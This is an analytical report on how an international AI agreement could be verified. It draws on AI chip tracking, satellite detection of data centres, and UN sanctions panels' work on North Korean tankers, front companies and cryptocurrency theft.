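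*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI on who owns the world's advanced AI chips and where they are. Of about 20.2 million chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Epoch could locate far fewer chips than it could match to owners. Its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Most of the chips outside the catalogue are presumably in legitimate use, so the figures are not direct evidence of smuggling.

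Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be much easier to control than existing ones, because so few factories make them. Monitors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it at an approved site. For chips already sold, an agreement would have to start with declarations from their owners.

### What the smuggling cases show

The United States has brought the best-known prosecutions, under its own export laws. In November 2025 it charged several people with smuggling chips to China through countries including Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three more over billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report,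 puts the March case at $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology. That would buy about 83,000 chips at $30,000 each, or fewer if it also covers the rest of each server. These are prosecutors' allegations, and the value of goods in an indictment doesn't show how many chips investigators have found in China.

The defendants in the March case included a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). If the charges are true, they show a weakness in any tracking system that relies on server makers to report where their machines went. Monitors would need to check a server maker's figures against the chip designer's and, at least sometimes, against the machines themselves.

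Estimates of total smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. That suggests trade of at least $800 million, though the period is unclear and Rounds was promoting a bill against smuggling. The low end of the institute's range would fill the imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips once, and the high end dozens of times. An agreement could not set a sensible limit on a country's computing power with estimates this uncertain.

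### Asking a chip where it is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of checking that chips have stayed where they should be. Inspectors can visit and count them, which requires access to the building but no new technology. Alternatively, the chips can prove their rough location over the internet.

In the remote check, a trusted server sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 500 km away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out China, which is well over 1,000 km away, but would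 not show whether the chip had moved to another building across town.

The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could use a small computer in Singapore to respond on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on them. They are concerned about states, which can afford better laboratories than most smugglers.

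No law in force requires such checks on a large scale, but the US Congress has come close. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. News reports disagree about what the bill would require. Asianet Newsable describes mandatory location verification, while ZDNet Korea says companies would not have to install tracking or remote shut-off functions. The bill's wording, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), largely explains the difference. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, but this could be software, hardware or regular audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the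 annual defence act.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says its representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but his account is consistent with software Nvidia announced in December 2025, which can show data centre operators where their chips are. The software is optional, so smugglers would not install it.

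The strongest objections to location checks probably concern security and privacy rather than feasibility. Nvidia has argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers a way in, although a chip that only answers location messages would be less dangerous than one that could be switched off from abroad. Customers may also not want their supplier or a foreign government to know where their computers are. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept location checks run by an American company, but they might accept checks that used an international body's servers, especially if the results gave only a general area.

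American chip companies also fear losing exports. Supporters reply that better checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. Three of the companies making that argument, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology and admitted in their letter to Congress that they would benefit, according to Sputnik.

### Making the owner produce the chip

Remote checks would not cover most chips already in use unless someone added a second processor to them, so inspectors would have to visit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the American bill requires only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating ones out. An agreement could avoid this serious flaw by giving inspectors the right to come at very short notice.

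They would not need to check every chip. Suppose that a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. If the inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random after they arrive and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the owner had sold only 100 chips, they would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. They should have each chip sign a message with its key, because a label proves little.

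This approach makes the registered owner account for the chip, so monitors don't have to search for it. It doesn't work for unregistered chips, for which the best source of information may be someone who works where the chips are kept or who arranged the sale. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of any fines resulting from their information. An international body could offer similar rewards, but it could not protect an engineer whose own government had approved the smuggling.

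A registered owner could also report that the 500 missing chips had broken and been scrapped. Chips do fail, so the agreement would have to require owners to keep failed chips for inspection or return them to the manufacturer.

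## Satellite images, ship tracking and the search for data centres

Inspectors can ask to see a registered chip only if they know which building to visit, and a secret data centre would not be registered. UN panels have never had to look for one, but they have spent years looking for ships and aircraft that operators were trying to hide. The panels have used commercial tracking services, photographs from governments and their usual letters requesting information.

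### A tanker that stopped transmitting

In late 2017 the Security Council banned North Korean ships from exchanging cargo with other ships at sea and capped the country's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. Foreign tankers kept supplying the country illegally, at first mostly through transfers at sea. In 2019 more of them sailed straight to the North Korean port of Nampo.

Large ships have to carry equipment for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position by radio. The system helps ships avoid collisions, but satellites and shore stations also pick up the signals, and companies sell the records. A crew that wants to hide its ship's location can switch the equipment off.

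The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea described one such tanker, the Tianyou, in its March 2020 report. A tracking database had received almost no signals from the ship since December 2018. Missing signals prove little by themselves, because equipment fails and crews sometimes hide from pirates. But in early 2019 the Tianyou exchanged cargo at sea with two North Korean tankers, the Ji Song 6 and the Chon Ma San. From July to October it called at Nampo at least four times, according to a government that the panel did not name.

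In cases like this, analysts look for images of two ships lying side by side, often joined by hoses. They compare each ship's length, deck layout and funnel markings with older photographs, and look up its owner, manager and insurer. The Tianyou's manager, a Singapore company, told the panel that it had tried to drop the owner as a client, partly because the ship's AIS was off. The owner had sold the ship two months before the Nampo deliveries began. The bill of sale gave the price as $200,000 in figures and one dollar in words. The buyer and seller were both Hong Kong companies. Like many shell companies, they were dissolved, both on the same day that November.

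### A tanker with another ship's name

Some oil traders had started to refuse ships with gaps in their AIS records. The crew of the Yuk Tung got around this by transmitting another ship's identity. In March 2019, the UN Panel of Experts called this the most sophisticated case of its kind so far.

In March 2018 the sanctions committee banned the Yuk Tung from every port. By 22 May the ship was broadcasting as the Maika, using the permanent hull number of a tanker called the Hika, which was anchored off Togo more than 7,000 miles away. The two tankers were identical and built in the same year. Someone had removed the letters "YT" from the Yuk Tung's funnel and painted the new name on its stern. The ship's AIS signal gave its flag as Panama, but its registration certificate came from Equatorial Guinea, which did not answer when the panel asked whether the certificate was a forgery.

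On 28 October the Yuk Tung met a tanker called the Ocean Explorer and took on 57,623 barrels of fuel worth $5.7 million, more than a tenth of North Korea's yearly allowance. A government gave the panel a picture of the two ships together. By then the real Hika had been on a beach in Bangladesh for nearly three weeks to be scrapped, so the ship in the picture could not have been the Hika.

The panel then traced the fuel back through the sellers. Hin Leong, a large Singapore oil trader, had sold it to another Singapore company, which believed the final customer was a building materials firm in the United Arab Emirates. The banks and a leading British insurer had noticed nothing. The panel accepted that Hin Leong had not known either. But the panel had written to Hin Leong in May suggesting a contract clause requiring proof of where fuel finally went, and the company had not adopted it.

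### How many barrels?

To show that North Korea had exceeded the cap, somebody had to estimate a total. The United States used simple arithmetic:

barrels delivered = number of deliveries × average tanker capacity × share filled.

The number of deliveries comes from imagery, and the tankers' capacity comes from ship records. The United States did not know how full the tankers were, so it calculated the total for several fill levels. The table gives the results for January to October 2019, taken from the panel's 2020 report. The panel did not give the half-full figure for foreign tankers, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in that column.

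| Share filled | All tankers | Foreign tankers only (64 deliveries) |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | Almost 3 times the cap | 560,000 barrels |
| Half | More than 4 times the cap | About 850,000 barrels |
| "Fully laden" | Almost 8 times the cap | 1,531,000 barrels |

"Fully laden" seems to mean 90 per cent full, which is the share behind the highest figure for foreign tankers. Those figures imply an average capacity of about 26,600 barrels:

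64 × 26,600 × 0.33 ≈ 560,000.

By the same reasoning, all the tankers together could have carried a little over 4 million barrels. To stay within the cap, they would have had to arrive no more than about one-eighth full on average. The true limit may have been lower, because China and Russia had also reported legal deliveries of about 409,000 barrels. If these were separate from the tankers' cargoes, four full foreign tankers would have used up the rest of the allowance.

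Russia objected to this method from the start. In July 2018 the United States said that tankers had called at North Korean ports at least 89 times in five months and that deliveries had already exceeded the cap. Russia asked how the United States had reached its estimate, and noted that the deliveries reported to the committee were still below the cap. The United States replied in September with images, three assumptions about how full the tankers were, and a new total of 148 deliveries. Russia called this "fragmentary information" and said that computer modelling could not justify stopping exports. It wanted the panel to investigate fully. The panel said in its 2019 report that it lacked "the definitive evidence" of a breach. When the United States and 25 other countries tried again in June 2019, Russia said a decision would be premature and China asked for more evidence.

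Russia's objection is reasonable about the exact amount, because a picture of a tanker at the offloading buoy does not show how much it pumped ashore, and the count came from the government that wanted exports stopped. It is a weak defence against the charge that North Korea broke the cap, because shipowners would have had to risk sanctions repeatedly to deliver tankers that were seven-eighths empty. But the objection was enough for legal exports to continue.

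There was also an avoidable dispute over units. States report refined fuel in tonnes, but the cap is in barrels and the resolution gives no conversion rate. A tonne of heavy fuel oil is about 6.4 barrels and a tonne of petrol about 8.4. The panel repeatedly asked the committee to choose a rate, and a couple of the panel's experts disagreed with the one it used in the meantime. An AI agreement with a compute threshold would similarly need to specify how to count operations at different precisions, because a chip can do many more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones.

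### Planes and ships to Libya

The panel on Libya tracked aircraft as well as ships, because foreign governments were arming both sides of a civil war in breach of a 2011 arms embargo. Some governments made little effort to hide the shipments. In May 2019 the cargo ship Amazon arrived in Tripoli from the Turkish port of Samsun and unloaded armoured vehicles. Supporters of the Tripoli government posted pictures online in which the vehicles were recognisable as a Turkish model. In its report that December, the panel named Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates as regular suppliers.

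Warships can prevent inspectors from checking a freighter's cargo even when its location is known. In June 2020 a Greek frigate on a European Union mission tried to inspect the Cirkin, a freighter travelling from Turkey to Libya. Turkish warships escorting the freighter refused to allow the inspection, saying that it carried medical supplies. The EU later sanctioned the freighter's operator for transporting military material.

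Aircraft broadcast their identity and position through ADS-B, a system similar to AIS, and hobbyists with cheap receivers share the signals online. In 2020 cargo planes repeatedly left the United Arab Emirates, flew towards Libya or western Egypt, and stopped transmitting before they landed. An investigator can compare how long the signal was missing with the flying time to a particular airfield, look for the plane in satellite images of the runway, and ask the airline for its flight logs and cargo papers. A faulty transmitter could explain one such flight, but it is much less likely to explain a steady run of them. A confidential panel report that leaked in 2020 counted 338 suspicious Russian military flights from Syria to Libya in nine months.

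None of this shows what was on board. Fighter jets are an exception because they are themselves the cargo and are visible on a runway. In May 2020 the US military published images of Russian-made jets in Libya and said their Russian markings had been painted over in Syria. Russian politicians called the claim false. The panel had no satellites and could hardly have produced such evidence by itself.

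### What the trackers missed

Most of the tanker photographs in the two North Korea reports came from unnamed governments, which chose what to hand over. The panel could still check their claims against commercial ship-tracking (AIS) records and the owners' papers. China complained that inaccurate information about a Chinese-flagged tanker, the Yun Hong 8, had made the case hard to investigate. But when a patrol hailed the ship in Mandarin, its crew answered and gave a home port in China. An Indian-flagged tanker had supplied the Yun Hong 8. The Indian-flagged tanker's owner first told the panel that the other ship was the Yun Hong 18, then corrected this after speaking to the captain of the Indian-flagged tanker.

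Companies can also offer innocent explanations for what pictures show. A Taiwanese shipping company said that the hoses between its tanker and a North Korean one had carried drinking water. Even if that were true, the transfer would have broken the ban, which covers any goods.

Many transfers happen when no satellite can see them. Suppose that a transfer takes six hours, a satellite passes once a day, and cloud hides the sea half the time. The chance of a usable picture is then

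0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. For a ship that makes ten such transfers, the chance of at least one picture rises to about 74 per cent. This is one reason why panels mostly catch repeat offenders. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, but their images show less of the paint and markings that identify a ship.

### What a data centre looks like from above

A week of cloud hardly affects a satellite search for data centres, because they don't move and take many months to build. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

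Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds large AI data centres and estimates their power. Its analysts begin with news, company announcements and planning permits, then look around a large building for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size has loading bays and lorries instead. As of 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalogue covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 78 per cent. This share is not directly comparable with the 15 per cent of chips in the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used, because newer chips count for more in a measure of capacity.

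Images are particularly useful for checking what companies say. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of its new data centre in Ajman was complete. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement. The steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permission for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after residents complained. Monitors of an AI agreement could likewise use images to check the sites and construction dates that states declare.

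### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its power. Epoch counts the cooling units, estimates each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and calculates

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit for the building implied.

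Other estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two either way. When Epoch checked its estimates against other evidence, such as known chip numbers, they came to between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. But Epoch had adjusted its model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could well be larger. Epoch says more broadly that 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have a true capacity between 71 and 140 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch's estimates for xAI's site in Memphis ran from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

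Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

A data centre's power is an increasingly poor guide to its computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's power for computing at 237 MW and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. Epoch expects the power to rise by two-thirds and the computing capacity to more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. An owner can also replace old chips with new ones without changing anything outside the building.

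### Small, buried and shared sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says large chillers are hard to hide. This is true of most of the largest sites, but Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious external fans.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. That figure is based on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. A smaller site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

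The imaginary cluster of ten thousand H100s would draw about 13 MW, just above that limit. Its owner could split it among ten ordinary-looking buildings, though training across several sites is harder because the chips have to keep exchanging data. The owner could also wait for more efficient chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a roughly 1.6-fold annual improvement in chips' performance per watt. If that continued for five years, the same computation would need about a tenth of the power, or a little over 1 MW.

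Scher and Thiergart note that monitors who detect underground construction may be unable to tell whether it is for a data centre. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw a heavy and fairly constant load. But so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. The monitors would also need the local electricity company to share its records, and a government with a secret site could forbid this or generate the power itself. Naval reactors can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so even a site with 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 130 MW, might not need the grid.

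AI developers often rent space in other companies' data centres under secret contracts, so a shared site is easy to see but it is hard to tell which developers use it. Epoch lists Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative".

### Why an image cannot show the computation

The petroleum estimate worked because tankers go to Nampo to deliver fuel, and even the lowest assumption about their cargo put North Korea over the cap. A data centre, by contrast, has many possible uses. If the whole Omaha site were used for one training run, at the speed per chip assumed for the imaginary cluster, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours. Using one per cent of its chips, it would take nearly five months. The building would look the same from above if it spent the whole time answering users' questions instead.

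A thermal imaging satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out features as small as 3.5 metres, which might be enough to show whether a data centre is running. The images would not show what its chips are calculating, because chips give off heat whatever the calculation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a "less robust" supplement to checks inside data centres and interviews with staff. Telling AI training from other computing would take something like a power meter at the site, a method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham have so far tested only on simulated data, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Monitors would also need permission to enter the site and install a meter, which they don't need to photograph it by satellite.

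## Following the money through front companies and cyber theft

A satellite can find a data centre without revealing who uses it, but the user has to pay somebody, and payments leave records. The North Korea panel had long experience following such records because the country's arms dealers usually traded through front companies.

### A shared fax number

In August 2016 Egypt stopped the Jie Shun, a ship carrying nearly 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades, most of them unassembled, under 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The shipping papers described the grenades as parts for an underwater pump and listed a hotel in Dalian, China, as the shipper's address.

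In its 2017 report, the UN Panel of Experts used the Jie Shun's papers to trace the companies and people connected to the ship. Its operator, K-Brothers Marine, shared a fax number with another firm, Bene Star Shipping. The man behind Bene Star had used that firm to register K-Brothers in the Marshall Islands. He had also arranged the ship's insurance and was its emergency contact. He told the panel that he was only a "consultant" and that K-Brothers was separate from him.

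A shared number or address proves little by itself, because agents who set up companies for a living may register hundreds of unrelated firms at one office. Investigators look for links that an agent would have no reason to create, such as a man insuring a ship he says he doesn't run. Payments are often better evidence, because people rarely pay bills for strangers.

### Glocom's radios

In July 2016 a government the panel did not name intercepted air cargo bound from China to a company in Eritrea. The panel's experts inspected the 45 boxes and found military radios, microphones that encrypt speech, antennas and camouflaged rucksacks. Some items had "Glocom" labels, and nearly all matched products on the website of Global Communications Co, or Glocom, which advertised military radios from Malaysia. The rucksacks were stiffened with cigarette packaging printed in Korean.

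The air waybills named a Beijing trading company as the shipper. Commercial databases listed the company's main shareholder as a director of another firm, which had shipped machine tools and related equipment to Eritrea in 2012. China searched two months of cargo and customs records and found no matching shipment from the mainland, so this part of the case remained incomplete.

Glocom was not on Malaysia's company register and had nobody at its listed address. Its website gave a Malaysian firm, International Golden Services, as its contact, and another Malaysian firm, International Global Systems, had registered the site. A Reuters story carried by Astro Awani reported that Kim Chang Hyok, a North Korean, was the founding director of International Golden Services and a director of four other companies. Arab News' *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says* reported that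 another North Korean, Ryang Su Nyo, held shares in International Global Systems.

Ryang also ran Pan Systems Pyongyang, a company in North Korea, and Kim was its representative in Malaysia. The panel had an invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers that listed the Pyongyang company's address. Glocom's stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", which probably stood for North Korea Pyongyang-Pan Systems.

Bank records then showed that Ryang had opened accounts at Daedong Credit Bank, a North Korean bank, in the names of Pan Systems and International Global Systems. She used them to pay more than 20 companies, mostly suppliers of electronics, radio parts and casings. Companies in Hong Kong sent some of Glocom's other payments through banks in New York. Money also came in from KOMID, the sanctioned North Korean arms exporter. The trade was very profitable. Glocom sold one radio for about $8,000 with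 accessories, and its five electronic cards were worth about $15 in total.

The panel also reported that North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, operated Pan Systems Pyongyang. The panel did not name its source, so outsiders have less reason to rely on this claim than on the invoice and the stamp, which the panel reproduced.

A Singapore company, also called Pan Systems, had set up the Pyongyang office with Ryang in the 1990s. Its director told the panel that he had known nothing of her activities for ten years. The panel found that she regularly met him in Singapore and that he made sure Kim would attend the company's annual staff dinner. These findings contradict his claim to have had little contact with the network, but they do not show that he knew about the radios.

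### How quickly the network recovered

Glocom's website went down soon after the panel wrote to the Malaysian firms. A replacement with no Malaysian contacts was online by mid-December 2016, according to Reuters. The panel asked Malaysia whether it would freeze the firms' assets and expel Kim, but had received no answer by the time it finished its report.

In February 2017, the day after Reuters published the draft findings, Malaysia's police chief said the authorities were striking both firms off the company register, as BusinessLIVE's *Malaysia strikes arms firms linked to North Korea from company registry* (2017) reported. Malaysia later told the panel that one Glocom-linked firm had stopped operating in 2014 and was dissolved in June 2018, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies. The panel recommended that the sanctions committee list Pan Systems Pyongyang,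 but the committee does not appear to have done so.

Closing the firms probably did the network little harm, because it had changed companies before. A Malaysian partner of Kim's told Malaysiakini, a news site, that International Global Systems closed in 2010, that International Golden Services replaced it in 2012, and that a third company followed in 2015. He said all three lost money. But the first company's name stayed on the account in Pyongyang until 2015, five years after he says it closed.

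Malaysia's decision to end visa-free entry for North Koreans may have done more damage. The Council on Foreign Relations links the decision to the murder of the North Korean leader's half-brother in Kuala Lumpur, and says visa-free access had given Pyongyang a base for procurement and finance. Even so, two shipments of Glocom radios reached the Ethiopian military in 2022, according to a draft panel report seen by NK News. In January 2023, Glocom's website advertised 15 radio systems.

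### Tracing stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea now appears to make far more from stealing cryptocurrency than it could from selling radios. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Each entry gives the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, which are strings of characters that don't name the owners.

After a theft, an investigator starts at the victim's address and follows the coins from one address to the next. If one transfer draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls them all. The trail becomes most useful when coins arrive at an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges have to identify their customers. The police can then ask the exchange for the account holder's name, and the exchange can freeze whatever is left in the account.

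Thieves try to break this trail with mixers, services that pool many customers' coins and pay out different ones. If 100 people each put in one coin and ten of the coins are stolen, an investigator who picks a withdrawal at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking a thief's. Investigators can improve those odds by looking for unusual amounts and quick withdrawals. Thieves also move money between blockchains and sell coins to brokers who don't ask for identification.

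In its last annual report, in March 2024, the UN panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The eleven-state Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) later counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion from January to September 2025, according to WorldECR (2025). The theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 figure. In January 2026 the US State Department said that thefts since the MSMT's report had brought the total for 2025 to over $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

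These totals average about $36 million a month over the panel's seven years and about $135 million a month over the MSMT's 21 months. Without the Bybit theft, the MSMT figure would be about $69 million. The comparison is rough because cryptocurrency prices rose and the two bodies may have counted differently.

### Who says it was North Korea?

A blockchain can show where stolen coins went, but not who stole them. To identify the thief, investigators compare the malware, the computers that controlled it and the route the money took with those from earlier cases. Security companies and governments hold most of this evidence. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI blamed North Korea and published a list of addresses holding the money. Anyone could check that the coins had gone to those addresses, but people outside the investigation had to rely on the FBI's claim that North Korea controlled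 the addresses.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has the same difficulty. Its joint statement says the report consolidates information from participating states, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) adds private-sector intelligence and open sources to that list. All eleven states oppose North Korea's weapons programme, and governments and security companies often draw on each other's work, so their agreement may rest on fewer independent findings than it seems to. The broad conclusion still looks sound, because researchers at competing companies have reached it over many years and thefts. An estimate for any one year is less reliable, because a few wrongly attributed cases could change it considerably.

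The monitors also have to connect the theft to a breach of sanctions. No UN resolution on North Korea bans cryptocurrency theft by name. That is probably why *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the MSMT's report, has a chapter on hackers' connections to entities on the UN list. One of those entities is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which the panel linked to Glocom.

The rules on workers are clearer. In December 2017 the Security Council gave states two years to send home almost all North Koreans earning money abroad. The MSMT nevertheless found thousands of North Korean information technology (IT) workers in at least eight countries. Many use false or borrowed identities and local addresses to get remote jobs with foreign companies, and their wages go to North Korea.

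### Frozen money and convictions

Investigators have been much better at tracing this money than at recovering it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said two months after the theft that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable and 28 per cent was not. Exchanges and others had frozen less than 4 per cent, or roughly $54 million.

Governments had not done much better with ordinary bank accounts. The panel noted in its 2017 report that no state had told the committee of any asset freeze during the reporting period. Belarus reported that a bank had blocked a customer's outgoing payments, but did not say whether the assets had been frozen. The panel also looked at several cases of smuggled cash and gold. Only Bangladesh had seized anything, taking $1.4 million of gold from a North Korean diplomat's hand luggage.

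Prosecutors have had some success against people who help the networks while living in countries with working courts. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean IT workers could appear to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million from over 300 companies. Such cases remove helpers who are hard to replace, but prosecutors usually cannot reach the workers themselves.

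### Hidden buyers of AI chips

A front company buying AI chips would find it harder to avoid banks than Glocom did. Glocom's parts were cheap. In 2014, Malaysian police arrested Ryang and two colleagues on suspicion of trying to smuggle $450,000 in cash out of the country. A thousand H100 chips would cost about $30 million, and few legitimate sellers would accept that much in cash.

An AI agreement could require sellers to record which account paid for the chips and who owned that account, so that monitors would not have to persuade a bank to disclose this later. A buyer would warrant a visit before the chips shipped if it was founded last year, its director also fronted twenty other firms, and the payment came from a third country. There may be an innocent explanation, since parent companies and leasing firms often pay for equipment, but monitors could ask for it while the seller still had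 the chips, which the UN panel could seldom do.

### Rented computing power

Someone who rents AI chips over the internet leaves no cargo to intercept. The cloud provider does have a bill, and monitors could use it to estimate the most computation the customer could have done:

maximum FLOP ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second.

If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A bill of that size would justify further questions, but investigators could not tell from it, or from a satellite image, whether the chips were used for training or something else.

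Companies that train on their own chips would have no rental bill, so this check would be most useful against a customer that cannot buy chips legally and rents them abroad.

As of late 2026, American cloud providers do not appear to have a general duty to verify foreign customers, although sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and firms. A rule that the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024 would create such a duty and extend it to foreign resellers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Providers would collect information including how each customer paid and the customer's email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, which are much the same clues that the panel used against Glocom. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department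 does not appear to have finalized it since.

A narrower requirement is in force under the January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter that wants case-by-case review must explain how the buyer will check its own customers, and must list any intended remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out the chips needs permission to give undisclosed users the parameters of models trained on those chips.

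If the US government shared that list, a panel could compare it with the buyer's bills a year later and ask about every customer who appeared only on the bills. But the list shows only the customers the buyer expected to serve when the exporter applied, and the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting chips that are already in, say, Malaysia.

Identity checks can also fail, as the employers of North Korean IT workers discovered. A customer with borrowed identity documents and a local address could pass the same checks at a cloud provider. Providers would need to keep monitoring customers after they signed up, for example by looking for several who paid from one bank account or logged in from the same computer.

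A reporting threshold for each provider would be easy to avoid. Suppose each provider reported any customer who used more than a million H100-hours in a year. A customer could rent just under that amount from eight providers in turn, saving the partly trained model and moving it to the next provider each time. The training run would use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but no provider would report it. An agreement would therefore need a body that could add up one owner's use across all providers, including use through front companies. The body would need to know who paid and for how many chip-hours, but it would not need the customer's data or models.

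## Standards of proof, right of reply and the naming of firms

Once a panel has linked a payment or a cargo to a company, it must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify naming the company in its report. No court reviews that decision, and the experts' legal immunity makes it hard for the company to sue.

### From draft to publication

Suppose a panel suspects an air freight company of flying rifles to a rebel group, and a pilot and an airport official have given the experts similar accounts of the flights. The experts first have to judge how far to trust each account. A specialist told Kapoor that the UN's lawyers advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it is unclear how consistently panels do this.

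The sources' independence matters as much as their number. If each source is wrong one time in five, two independent sources will both be wrong about 4 per cent of the time. If one source heard the claim only from the other, the chance that both are wrong stays close to 20 per cent.

A former expert whom Kapoor cites says panels usually apply a standard closer to the balance of probabilities, meaning that an allegation is more likely to be true than false. They do not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal court would. This standard is more worrying when a panel names many firms than when it names one. If a panel named 100 firms and was 70 per cent sure of each, it should expect about 30 of them to be innocent.

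The panel then writes to the freight company, sets out the allegation and asks for an answer by a deadline. The experts also have to agree on the report's text, and panels have argued over whether this takes consensus or only a large majority. The sanctions committee discusses the finished report but cannot order the panel to change it, though any committee member can delay its publication.

Few of these steps are binding, as the table shows.

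| Step | Where it comes from | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a report by a set date | The Council resolution that creates or renews the panel | Yes |
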